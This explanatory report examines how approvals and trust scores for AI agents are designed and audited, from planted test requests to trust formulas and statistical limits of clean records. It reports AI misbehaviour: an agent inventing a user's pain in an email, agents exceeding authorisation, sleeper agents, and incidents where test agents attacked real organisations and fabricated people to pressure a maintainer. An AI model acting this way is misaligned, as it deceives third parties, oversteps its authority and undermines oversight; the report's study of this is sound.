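If attention is limited, an agent could ask less often and at better moments. It could show Ruth a plan on Sunday evening instead of interrupting her 40 times a week. The plan might be to pay the electricity bill up to $180, ask the dentist for an earlier appointment, and get a quote from the plumber. A refusal would be more informative because she would have had time to think and had probably considered it.

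Claude Code users reject plans 13 times as often as individual prompts. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% wanted an agent to stop for changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% for ambiguous instructions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires. It finds an inverted U, in which more requests presumably help at first and then do harm, and names a study with real reviewers as the next step.

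Larger requests also leave room to show consequences. Hossain and colleagues built a screen that quotes the user's original instruction, lists the relevant earlier steps and states the combined effect of the action. Participants who saw it approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests, compared with 55.0% for the conventional prompt. A plain log of the same facts brought the figure down to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from the extra information, and the gain from organising it better was uncertain. The fuller screen took a median of 33 seconds per decision, about twice as long as the conventional prompt. Ruth could spend that long on each request if she had five a week, but hardly if she had 200.

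In the 30-person study in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, willingness to accept an agent's help was 26.7% when the agent's work was correct but competed with what the person was doing. It rose to 97.8% when the agent worked in the person's idle time, even though the output then needed correction. Better timing clearly makes people more willing to accept help, but it doesn't necessarily make their approval better evidence of real agreement, because participants accepted the worse work more often.

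The rejected plans also do not prove that developers would notice a dangerous step. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, which shows only that she read it. Testing whether developers notice danger would require planting dangerous steps in plans, and Anthropic reports no such test.

The main objection to asking less often is that it leaves more to the agent. If Ruth approves "get a quote from the plumber", the agent decides what to tell him, and it may mention her hospital visit. Yan tested one way of reducing requests. A group of 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group that decided on everything.

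Overall, the group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group without them. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 66.8% of the prompts for actions beyond the task, compared with 40.3% in the group without rules. Yan's design doesn't let us determine why, and the groups saw somewhat different sets of prompts. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people will use the attention they save to examine the remaining requests more closely.

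Automatic review can take over some of the decisions, but it also makes mistakes about consent. In a test, an early version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user's instruction to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. An issuer that counts every approval as agreement to whatever followed makes much the same error.

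*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the agents often leave people to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that offers little transparency or control.

A reasonable compromise is to let one approval cover several actions, but only within limits that the person has seen and that ordinary software enforces. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* works roughly this way. It reuses an earlier approval when a new action falls within that approval's limits, and it allowed 41.9% of actions without a new prompt. Any action outside the limits should require the person's approval. The agent shouldn't decide which actions are outside them, and it shouldn't describe a plan's effects on its own, because it can word the plan persuasively.

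### How to test a set of approvals

An issuer or auditor can check whether a set of approvals means anything with five tests. None is sufficient alone.

1. Compare decision times with reading times. A request of 30 words takes most people seven or eight seconds to read, so a log full of one-second approvals shows that nobody read them. Longer times prove less, because Ruth may have put the phone down. In Yan's study, the group with rules spent about nine seconds on each prompt and the group without them about eight, yet the group with rules approved more overreach.

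2. Break refusals down by risk. Someone other than the operator should sort the requests into risk levels. A person who reads will usually refuse risky requests more often than routine ones. Yan's participants who decided on everything approved a call to the airport 88.2% of the time but a public post about their travels only 20.6% of the time. If Ruth refuses 3% at every level, she is probably not distinguishing between them. A flat rate could also mean that the agent's risky requests were all reasonable, so this test needs the next one.

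3. Plant test requests that the person should refuse. They should look like ordinary requests, vary in difficulty and arrive at different times of day, and the software must block the action whatever the answer. Ruth should know beforehand that tests will occur, though not when, and should learn the result afterwards. An outside auditor should choose the requests, because an operator could pick ones that are easy to spot. Too many tests would make her more alert than usual and inflate the result.

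4. Ask what the person remembers. An hour or a day later, the auditor could ask Ruth whom she paid, how much she allowed and what information the agent shared. Memory fades even for people who read carefully, so questions about the main effect are fairer than questions about details. Hossain and colleagues tested understanding during their study, and participants with the conventional prompt answered 57.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 81.7% for those with the fullest display.

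5. Count reversals and complaints. Cancelled payments, withdrawn permissions and disputes suggest that some approvals were mistakes. Yan's study ended by listing what the agent had done and asking participants whether each action was "Not what I wanted", and an operator could send Ruth the same question every month. It is also worth comparing approvals with what people said beforehand. Of 56 prompts for actions that Yan's participants had earlier said the assistant should "never" take on its own, they approved 24. They may have reconsidered, but an auditor should ask. A low complaint rate is weak evidence if people never learn what the agent did, and the plumber has no button to press.

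An issuer should repeat the tests, because people's attention can change. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Their position paper argues from earlier research and presents no new measurement. If they are right, Ruth's careful approvals in March are weak evidence of how careful she will be in October.

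### How planted requests change the reading of a 97% approval rate

Ruth has approved 970 of 1,000 real requests. Suppose that, over the same months, an auditor adds 40 test requests that she would clearly not want, such as giving a marketing firm access to her mailbox or paying a stranger $400. She refuses 6 of the 40, or 15%.

If she also refuses 15% of the real requests that she doesn't want, and all 30 of her real refusals were of such requests, then the total number of unwanted requests is about:

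30 ÷ 0.15 = 200

She refused 30 of these, so she approved about 170. On this estimate, she would have refused more than one in six of the 970 requests she approved if she had read them. If she had refused 38 of the 40 planted requests, the same calculation would give about 32 unwanted requests, and she would have approved only 2 of them. The approval rate is 97% in both cases.

The figure of 170 is rough. With only 40 planted requests, chance alone leaves a range from about 70 to almost 400. Real unwanted requests are often subtler than planted ones, in which case she misses more of them and the true number is higher. The number is lower if some of her 30 refusals were slips or responses to requests that came at a bad moment. It could be zero if the agent never asked for anything she didn't want and all 30 refusals were accidents.

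The test shows that Ruth's approvals are weak evidence of whether her agent behaves well or badly, so the issuer shouldn't raise the agent's score because of them. The issuer could instead publish the two figures together, 97% of real requests approved and 15% of test requests refused, and look for evidence that doesn't depend on Ruth's attention, such as whether each payment stayed within the limits she had set.

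## How a trust score is computed

An issuer computes a trust score by choosing which log entries count, marking each one as good or bad, weighting the marks, reducing their weight as they age, and combining them into one number. Issuers make these choices so differently that the same log can get a nearly perfect score from one issuer and a very low score from another.

The formulas below are public, so anyone can redo the calculations. Most come from small software projects, unfinished drafts and research papers, and their publication isn't evidence that any bank or shop uses them.

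### Which events count

Issuers mostly count what their own software can record. KavachOS, a toolkit that checks agents' calls against their permissions, counts the calls it allowed or denied, according to its documentation, *Trust scoring*. When Ruth's agent emailed the receptionist that Ruth was in severe pain, a toolkit like this would have allowed the email and counted it in the agent's favour. A denied call counts against the agent even though the toolkit stopped it before it could do harm.

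Attestix's *Reputation Scoring Guide* gives each interaction 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success and 0 for failure. In its sample code, the program that creates the agent also records these outcomes, so an operator could be scoring its own agent. *SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026), an individual internet draft that expired in September, proposes counting verified browser tasks and settled payments. In *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an AI model judges whether the instructions that agents send one another are safe, and a panel of other agents decides the doubtful cases.

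One event can also earn credit for something nobody checked. AgentMesh is the part of Microsoft's toolkit that scores agents. According to Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a completed task earns full marks for both output quality and policy compliance. A failed task reasonably lowers only the output quality score, because the agent may still have followed the rules. But an agent can also complete a task by breaking the rules.

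Some inputs have little to do with the agent's work. According to Collibra's *AI trust score*, the company's score updates when someone links a related record, moves the agent to a new lifecycle stage or completes an assessment. HOL's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score Methodology* gives a default weight of 6 to results from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models, and a weight of 1 to checks on an agent's real outputs.

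### One history, three formulas

Suppose an agent has made 1,000 calls in 40 days. The software allowed 990 and denied 10, and it flagged one of the 10 as an anomaly because the agent seemed to be trying to gain extra access.

**Counting with bonuses and penalties.** KavachOS starts every agent at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. It adds a point for every 100 allowed calls, up to 25 points, and 10 points once the agent is more than 30 days old. It subtracts 5 points for each denial and another 10 for each anomaly:

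50 + 9 − (10 × 5) − 10 + 10 = 9

This puts the agent in the lowest band, "untrusted". (The page also lists 5 points for agents older than 7 days, but its worked example applies only the larger age bonus.)

The score is so low because the formula counts denials without dividing by the number of calls, so one denial cancels 500 allowed calls. An agent of the same age with 99 allowed calls and one ordinary denial would also have a 1% denial rate but would score 55. Denials never expire and allowed calls can earn at most 25 points, so an agent with 17 denials can never rise above zero.

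The documentation is also inconsistent. The highest possible score is 85, or 90 if both age bonuses apply, so no agent can reach the "elevated" band, which starts at 95. One example shows a score of 72 with a denial rate of 1.4%. That score takes at least 1,200 allowed calls, and at that denial rate the penalties would be far too large for an agent to reach it. Anyone who wants to use this score should test the software itself.

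**A moving average.** Attestix uses an exponential moving average with a weight of 0.08, which means that each new mark moves the score 8% of the way toward itself:

new score = 0.92 × old score + 0.08 × new mark

If we count allowed calls as successes and denied calls as failures, 990 successes in a row bring the score to almost exactly 1. Ten denials at the end then reduce it to 0.92¹⁰, or about 0.43, which is in the "At Risk" band. If 100 or more allowed calls follow the ten denials, the score is about 1.00.

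The agent at 0.43 needs only eight more successes to get back above 0.70, where the "Trusted" band starts. The latest 50 outcomes carry more than 98% of the weight. Ruth's agent has 10,000 logged actions, but its score would depend almost entirely on the last 50, which could all be opened emails.

**A Beta distribution.** This is a standard way to represent uncertainty about a rate. It has two parameters, α and β, which grow with the number of successes and failures. A common starting point is α = β = 1, the "uniform prior", under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any evidence arrives. The score is the expected success rate:

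α / (α + β) = (1 + 990) / (2 + 1,000) ≈ 0.99

With this much evidence, the prior hardly matters and the score is close to the plain success rate. The order of the calls doesn't affect the score, and the anomaly counts the same as any other denial.

| Formula | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| KavachOS | 9 of 100 | Ten denials cost 50 points, however many calls the agent made |
| Attestix, denials last | 0.43 | The latest calls dominate |
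| Attestix, denials 100 or more calls ago | 1.00 | The denials have faded |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.99 | 99% of calls succeeded |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but the formulas measure different things. The count mainly reflects how often the agent has ever tried something forbidden, the moving average reflects how its latest few dozen calls went, and the Beta estimate gives its overall success rate. What the agent was trying to do in the ten calls matters more than which formula is used. A score of 0.99 seems about right if Ruth's calendar permission had expired and the agent tried to use it ten times, but 9 out of 100 is closer if it tried ten times to get into her savings account. A relying party would have to see the log entries to know which had happened.

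### Harsher treatment of failures

Many designers want failures to weigh more than successes, because a stolen payment does more harm than a correctly booked appointment does good. Li and colleagues build this into a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. A safe action adds ω to α, where ω is larger for more critical tasks. An unsafe action adds ω × Ψ to β, where Ψ is a penalty factor much greater than 1.

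If ω is 1 and we start again from the uniform prior, the score of the agent with ten denials drops from 0.99 to 0.91 with a penalty factor Ψ of 10, and to 0.50 with a factor of 100. The choice of Ψ largely determines the score, so a relying party needs to know its value.

The method is meant to catch sleeper agents, which behave well until something triggers them. Li and colleagues write that one malicious action can cause a "rapid trust collapse", after which the system isolates any agent whose score is below a threshold such as 0.3. But the more safe actions an agent has taken, the less one unsafe action lowers its score, and a patient sleeper agent would have taken many. After 990 safe actions, one unsafe action would push the score below 0.3 only if the penalty were above 2,300.

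The tests mixed five ordinary coding tasks with each attack, which gave the bad agents little time to build up trust. The defence succeeded more than 86% of the time, but this is weak evidence that it would work against an agent with a record of 10,000 clean actions.

The same difficulty is worse in *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), which scores agents that write to a shared memory. Flagged content lowers an agent's score by 0.03 and a verified recall raises it by only 0.015, which should make trust harder to gain than to lose, but the formula also divides every change by 1 + 0.01*n*, where *n* is the number of signals so far. An agent that starts at 1.0 falls below the blocking threshold of 0.3 after about 27 flagged items in a row. An agent that is still at 1.0 after 10,000 signals would fall below it only after about 2,650.

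Sign errors can also turn a penalty into a reward. AEGIS's *AGP-1 Trust Model & Actor Reputation* multiplies an agent's success rate over 30 days by e^(−penalty) and lists the penalty for a critical failure, such as data loss, as −0.3. If a programmer copied the formula as written, the two minus signs would cancel and a critical failure would raise this part of the score by 35%. The designers presumably meant to lower it.

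### How old events fade, and how much evidence remains

Old evidence should count for less, because agents change. In the moving average, each new event reduces the weight of earlier ones. Stone instead uses a 90-day window, so a failed payment counts fully on day 90 and not at all on day 91. Other formulas reduce the weight of evidence gradually over time, and they differ in what happens to an inactive agent's score.

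*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a system called Cairn, in which a rating loses half its weight every three days and an idle agent's score drifts back to the prior. If our agent's 1,000 calls had all just been recorded as ratings of equal weight, then after 30 idle days its score would be about 0.66, backed by the equivalent of one rating. Only new evidence from third parties can restore the score.

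*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents edit together, shrinks both parameters in the same proportion. The idle agent would keep its score of 0.99 while the recorded evidence for it steadily decreased, and a relying party that looked only at the score would not notice.

Microsoft's draft specification *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026) penalizes idleness more severely. By default, an agent loses 2 points an hour after its last positive signal, down to a minimum of 100. If Ruth's agent had 900 of 1,000 points and she turned it off for a two-week holiday, it would come back with 228. The default rules revoke an agent's credentials below 300. A low score could therefore mean that the agent had attacked someone or that it had been turned off.

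It seems better for an idle agent to drift toward "unknown" than toward "untrustworthy", as long as the issuer reports the amount of evidence separately. *Tempting the Agent* separates the two in its economic model, using one variable for the reputation score and another for the depth of the record behind it. Agents with the same score can have very different amounts of evidence. With a uniform prior, an agent with 89 successes and no failures also scores 0.99, but its true success rate has a 95% chance of being between about 0.96 and 1.00, compared with 0.982 and 0.995 for the agent with 1,000 calls. These ranges assume that past calls are typical of future ones, which could easily be false if the agent has a new task or a new model.

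### Weighted sums and the substitution problem

A composite score combines several component scores. AgentMesh uses five, and Microsoft gives them these default weights:

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 0.25 |
| Security | 0.25 |
| Output quality | 0.20 |
| Resource efficiency | 0.15 |
| Collaboration with other agents | 0.15 |

Each component is a moving average with a weight of 0.1, and the total is their weighted sum on a scale of 1,000. Now suppose an agent gets zero for policy compliance and full marks for everything else:

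1,000 × (0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 1) = 750

Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a companion draft, defines "trusted" as a score of 700 to 899. So an agent that breaks every policy can still be "trusted" if it is secure, competent, efficient and cooperative with other agents. If it also scored zero for security, it would have 500 points, the same as a new agent.

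A plain weighted sum is risky because good results on one component make up for bad results on another at a fixed rate. Here, full marks for resource efficiency and collaboration are worth 300 points, which more than offsets the 250 lost on policy compliance. Someone whose private messages an agent leaked is unlikely to accept its low computing costs as compensation.

A score of zero for policy compliance is an extreme case, partly because every completed task raises that component. An agent that broke a policy once for every nine tasks it completed would stay around 0.9 on it. AgentMesh also has safeguards outside the sum. A monitor quarantines an agent for 15 minutes after ten denied attempts to use a capability, and another part of the software can subtract up to 100 points for a serious event. But a relying party that receives only the total can't tell whether any of these safeguards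 was triggered.

Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, limit substitution with a cap. Their framework, which they built in an internship programme of India's electronics and IT ministry, scores recorded test runs on ten components:

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Instruction integrity (whether the user's instruction survived unaltered) | 0.15 |
| Tool correctness | 0.15 |
| Planning | 0.10 |
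| Tool selection | 0.10 |
| Tool invocation | 0.10 |
| Alignment (whether the model's safety reasoning is sound) | 0.10 |
| Memory | 0.08 |
| Tool faithfulness (whether the answer matches what the tools returned) | 0.08 |
| Security | 0.08 |
| Execution integrity | 0.06 |

With these weights alone, an agent that scores zero for security and 100 for everything else would get a total of 92. The cap limits the total to 30 whenever security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or less, so this agent gets 30.

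The cap is an improvement, but it covers only the components on its list. An agent with zero for alignment and full marks elsewhere would still get 90. The cap also makes the total drop sharply at the threshold. With 100 on everything else, a security score of 30 gives a total of 94.4, while a security score of 29.9 gives 30. An AI model judges many of the components, and its scores are surely not accurate to a tenth of a point. Nag and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet calibrated the weights against evidence.

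A smoother alternative is to multiply the components. Varyon's *Framework Spec*, from a small project, uses a weighted geometric mean of four behavioural components, each with a minimum of 0.01. If a component with a weight of 0.30 is at the minimum and the others are perfect, the score is 100 × 0.01^0.30, or about 25. A weighted sum would give about 70. Applied to AgentMesh's five weights, the same method would lower the 750 to about 316.

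However, multiplication lowers the total score for every weak component, including those where the weakness hurts nobody. If AgentMesh multiplied its components, an agent that wasted computing power but treated people well would also score about 500 of 1,000. It seems better to cap the total when one of the few components that represent serious harm is low, as long as the issuer chooses those components with the affected people in mind and reports when the cap applied. Hood likewise advises against a linear average and says provenance and attestation should dominate when they are low. Those two components protect against impostors but not against a properly identified agent that behaves badly.

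An outsider should be able to recompute a trust score, whatever the formula. HOL publishes its weights, and the five component scores and weights in its example do give the stated total of 87.4. DRD, another project, also publishes a worked example, with weights of 40% for behaviour, 25% for endorsements and other relationships, 20% for compliance and 15% for recency. But DRD's *Why a Trust Score?* describes different components, including policy coverage at 20% and transparency at 15%, so a relying party would have to ask which formula produced the score.

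### Endorsements passed through a network

The formulas described so far score an agent on its own record. A network formula instead scores an agent by who vouches for it and who vouches for them. The best-known example is PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them.

Suppose each agent splits its vote equally among the agents it endorses, and a vote is worth as much as the score of the agent that casts it. The dentist's booking agent endorses only Ruth's agent. The bank's agent endorses both Ruth's agent and the dentist's. Ruth's agent endorses only the bank's. Call their scores *r* for Ruth's agent, *d* for the dentist's and *b* for the bank's, and let them add up to 1:

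r = d + b/2, d = b/2, b = r

The solution is 0.4 for Ruth's agent, 0.2 for the dentist's and 0.4 for the bank's. For large networks, software starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. *Deliberative Curation* does this with a related method called EigenTrust and blends the result with each agent's own Beta score.

The 0.4 is a share of the network's trust, not a success rate, so it can fall just because other agents gain endorsements. It also depends on the endorsers' criteria. The dentist's booking agent may endorse Ruth's agent because it answers promptly and confirms every appointment, and the message about severe pain wouldn't change that.

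A single score also doesn't show what an agent is good at. *TrustFlow* (2026) passes reputation through the network as a vector with a separate value for each topic, so that praise for translation doesn't make an agent look good at payments. Tomašev and colleagues would replace the score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each covering one kind of work.

Endorsements can transfer a reputation that the agent hasn't earned. In DRD's example, the owner's reputation is part of the agent's score. Microsoft's companion draft limits such transfers. If agent A trusts B and B trusts C, A must not automatically trust C, and endorsements are informational because nobody signs them yet. But when an agent fails in AgentMesh, the software also takes points from agents that have dealt with it, up to two steps away. If a plumbing company's agent were hacked, Ruth's agent could lose up to 15 points for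 having booked a repair, assuming that direct contacts count as one step. The deduction may be a sensible precaution against an attack that spreads, but it isn't evidence about how Ruth's agent behaves.

### What a new agent gets

A new agent has no record, so its first score is a policy decision by the issuer.

| System | Starting score |
|---|---|
| Stone's SwarmScore | 0 of 1,000 |
| DRD | "Unverified", 0 to 49 of 100 |
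| Hood's AGTP-TRUST | 0.40 to 0.60 of 1 |
| KavachOS | 50 of 100 |
| Microsoft's AgentMesh | 500 of 1,000 |
| Li and colleagues' DynaTrust | 1.0 of 1 |
| *SuperLocalMemory* | 1.0 of 1 |

Starting agents with full trust can make sense inside one company's system, where the operator installed them all, but it would be reckless with strangers. DynaTrust replaces an isolated agent with a copy that has the same role but a clean memory and trust record. This probably helps if the fault was in the memory, but if it was in the model, the copy has the same fault and full trust.

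SwarmScore multiplies success rates by volume. An agent can earn up to 400 points for browser tasks, with full credit requiring 100 sessions in 90 days, and up to 600 for payments, with full credit requiring 50 transactions. An agent with ten perfect sessions and five perfect payments gets 100 points. This prevents a new agent from getting a high score after a few lucky successes, but it also means that a careful agent that does little work will always get a low one.

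A middle score such as 0.5 is ambiguous because it can mean either no evidence or a mixed record. It can also be a generous starting score for a new agent. In KavachOS, a new agent starts at 50, while an agent with 990 allowed calls can have a score of 9, so an operator has an obvious reason to re-register the old agent under a new name.

New agents can also raise their scores quickly. If all five AgentMesh components start at their midpoints, 21 completed tasks are enough to lift an agent from 500 to 700, because each task raises both output quality and policy compliance. An agent could do that in a morning of sorting email. Microsoft's draft lets a parent agent cap the score of an agent it delegates to, and *Deliberative Curation* assigns tiers by both score and number of interactions, which limits newcomers' influence. Counting interactions is the simpler safeguard, though it would work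 better if the interactions had to resemble the task at hand.

### What the components of AGTP-TRUST measure

Hood's draft names five standard components, which could measure an agent's identity, competence, obedience to rules or care for the people it affects.

| Component | Inputs | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | How the registry verified the agent, the standing of the platform that registered it, its chain of signatures | Identity |
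| Attestation | Technical evidence about the software that ran | Identity, in the sense of which software it was |
| Behavioural history | Breaches of scope, zone and budget limits; correct escalations; rejected confirmations; time in service | Obedience to rules |
| Peer reputation | Reports from other agents and outside authorities | Not yet defined; it could be competence or care, depending on what peers report |
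| Compliance | Up-to-date attestation, response to revocations, cooperation with audits | Obedience to rules, often the operator's more than the agent's |

None of the five inputs directly measures competence or care for people. An agent could book the wrong dentist every week without exceeding its scope or budget. The closest input to a measure of care is "correct escalations", which presumably credits an agent for handing over a decision it shouldn't make alone. If Ruth's agent had asked her how bad the pain was, its score might have improved. It invented the pain instead, and no breach appears in the record.

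Hood recognises part of this problem. He warns that a score based mainly on the issuer's own policies shows others only whether the issuer trusts the agent, and he recommends using observable evidence such as scope violations. But a scope violation is also a breach of a rule someone wrote, so it is good evidence about people's interests only if the rule protects those interests.

In the draft's example, an agent scores 0.95 for provenance, 0.80 for attestation, 0.70 for behavioural history and 0.85 for compliance, with no value for peer reputation. Its composite score is 0.78, although the plain average of the four values is about 0.83. The draft allows this difference, but the weights can't be worked out from one example. An issuer can also add its own components, so it could measure how the agent treats third parties, but it would need evidence from a source other than the agent's log.

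### Whether any formula uses evidence of consent

None of the formulas above takes a consent record as a direct input. They use permissions, policy violations, completed tasks, payments, endorsements and benchmark results, but they don't measure whether Ruth understood a request or had withdrawn her approval before the agent acted.

AGTP-TRUST comes closest to measuring consent, because it counts rejected confirmations. A rejection suggests that the agent proposed something the other party didn't want. But an agent that never asks for confirmation gets no rejections, and one that asks a tired person gets very few. Hood lists the method for calculating behavioural history as unfinished, so issuers would have to solve this problem themselves.

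SwarmScore uses payments made under AP2, a protocol whose mandates record what a buyer authorised, but it scores the seller's agent on whether those payments settled. Disputed or refunded payments lower the agent's success rate, so the score may reflect some purchases that the buyer never wanted. Unwanted purchases that nobody notices still count as successes. Stone recommends "explicit consent", but he means that the agents being scored should agree to a public score. He acknowledges that the score doesn't measure honesty, safety behaviour or goal alignment.

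KavachOS offers approval requests as a separate feature. Its sample code asks for approval when the trust score is low, but the answers don't change the score. In AgentMesh, an operator could write a consent rule that affects policy compliance, but because the score is a weighted sum, good output quality could compensate for breaking the rule.

An issuer using consent evidence could check whether a valid mandate covered each action at the time, and count actions taken after consent was withdrawn. It should report the result separately from the trust score or use it to cap the score. It could also plant test requests, as described earlier, to decide how much weight to give approvals. These checks wouldn't show how the agent treated the receptionist or the plumber, so the issuer would have to ask them.

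## What a history of compliance can and cannot show

Every trust score depends on the assumption that an agent's past behaviour is a guide to its future behaviour. This is mostly right for frequent failures, but for rare and serious ones, even a long record with no violations is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What a record shows well

Common failures show up quickly in a record. *DelegationBench* (2026) reports results from AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their authority. Across four models, agents acted outside their authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) gives 19.2%, which may come from the same tests. An agent that overstepped in 10.5% of its tasks would have a 96% chance of overstepping at least once in its first 30. The tasks were hard cases, so the rate in ordinary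 work is probably lower. Even a failure that happened once in a few hundred actions would appear many times in Ruth's log, provided someone noticed it.

Unlike complaints, a log also includes the actions that went well. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' reports of failed delegation and counted 498 in which the agent went beyond the task, 276 in which it took a consequential step without asking, and 81 in which it asked unnecessarily. Users seem to complain more about agents that ask too little than too much. Calculating failure rates from these counts would require knowing how many tasks went smoothly.

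An issuer can use a log to compare versions of an agent. If one version committed 10 violations in 10,000 actions and the next committed 30, the difference is probably real. A difference between zero and three is much weaker evidence, because if the two versions were equally reliable, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that the new version committed all three violations. A log can also show a sudden change. If the software normally blocks one of the agent's calls a week and then blocks ten in a day, something has changed, though the cause could be anything from an expired permission to an attack.

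Records are probably most useful after something has gone wrong. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed unusual data transfers from a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they found that agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. The exercise used seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

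AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. Its staff then worked out what each agent had done by scanning the transcripts automatically and reading them. Without the transcripts, they would have had little more than some odd network traffic and one suspicious code change. Such records may also matter in court. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI because about 700 of its agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

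The AISI transcripts allow a rough comparison of models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). A difference this large would rarely occur by chance if the runs were independent, but some weren't, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

### The limit on a clean record

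Suppose that each action has the same probability *p* of being a violation, and that the actions are independent. The chance that *n* actions contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible, we can set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If an agent has no violations in n independent interactions, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the "rule of three". Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, because people tend to call a treatment safe after a small trial without side effects.

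Ruth's agent has 10,000 clean actions, so the bound is 0.03%. At that rate, the agent would commit about 300 violations in its next million actions. The true rate could be zero. But if a thousand agents all had a true rate of 0.03%, about 50 would complete 10,000 actions without a violation, and a bank that looked only at the records couldn't tell those 50 from perfect agents.

The argument comes from engineering. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, applied it to safety-critical software such as aircraft controls, where the target can be as low as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show by testing alone that software meets that target, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that if all we know about a program is that it has run for some time without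 a failure, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without one. By the same reasoning, Ruth's agent has about an even chance of getting through its next 10,000 actions cleanly.

American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

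Agents act more often than cars crash, but Ruth's agent would still need three million actions without a violation to bring the bound down to one violation in a million actions. At 50 actions a day, that would take 164 years.

The bound of 0.03% is also too low for most real records, for two reasons. First, people miss violations. If reviewers catch a share *d* of them, the chance that an action leads to a recorded violation is p × d, and the bound becomes 3/(n × d). In Anthropic's permission-prompt study, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If Ruth's reviewers caught violations at that rate, the bound would be 3/1,360, or about 0.22%. A violation rate of 0.22% would mean about 2,200 violations in the next million actions.

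The other reason is that most actions, such as opening an email from the power company, offer no chance to do harm. If only 100 of the 10,000 actions gave the agent an opportunity to do something seriously wrong, the record contains 100 trials, and the bound is about 3% per opportunity.

| Assumption about the 10,000 clean actions | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch every violation, and every action is an opportunity | 0.03% per action |
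| Reviewers catch 13.6% of violations | 0.22% per action |
| Only 100 actions were opportunities | 3% per opportunity |
| Only 100 were opportunities, and reviewers catch 13.6% | 22% per opportunity |

As long as the agent's work stays the same, a violation rate of 3% of opportunities is no worse than 0.03% of all actions. If 1% of the next million actions are opportunities, both rates allow 300 violations. The totals differ if the work changes. If Ruth let the agent manage her savings and half of those million actions became opportunities, the 3% rate would allow 15,000 violations.

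All of these bounds assume a constant violation rate, independent actions, and future work that resembles past work, and a real agent could easily break these assumptions. The correction for missed violations also assumes that reviewers miss them at random, but people are more likely to miss subtle ones. Independence is especially doubtful. If the agent sent 200 nearly identical emails to confirm appointments, it faced roughly one situation 200 times. If the log consisted of 50 kinds of situation and the agent always reacted the same way to each, *n* would be closer to 50 than to 10,000, and the bound would be about 6% per new kind of situation.

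AISI's results show how little can be concluded from a small clean record. The five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs between them. Their pooled results are still consistent with a true rate of unsanctioned actions of up to about 7% per run. For a single model, with an average of about nine runs, the limit is close to 30%. The results therefore don't establish that these five models are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

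### Violations that nobody logged or noticed

A record can look clean for months because nobody has searched it properly. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

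In August, Anthropic found that its search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them, and a Claude model reviewed those and found the same four incidents again. The company that runs Ruth's agent surely couldn't search on this scale, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no developer besides Anthropic could.

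Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If an auditor had picked 10,000 of those runs at random and read every one without error, the auditor would still have had a 64% chance of finding none of the six.

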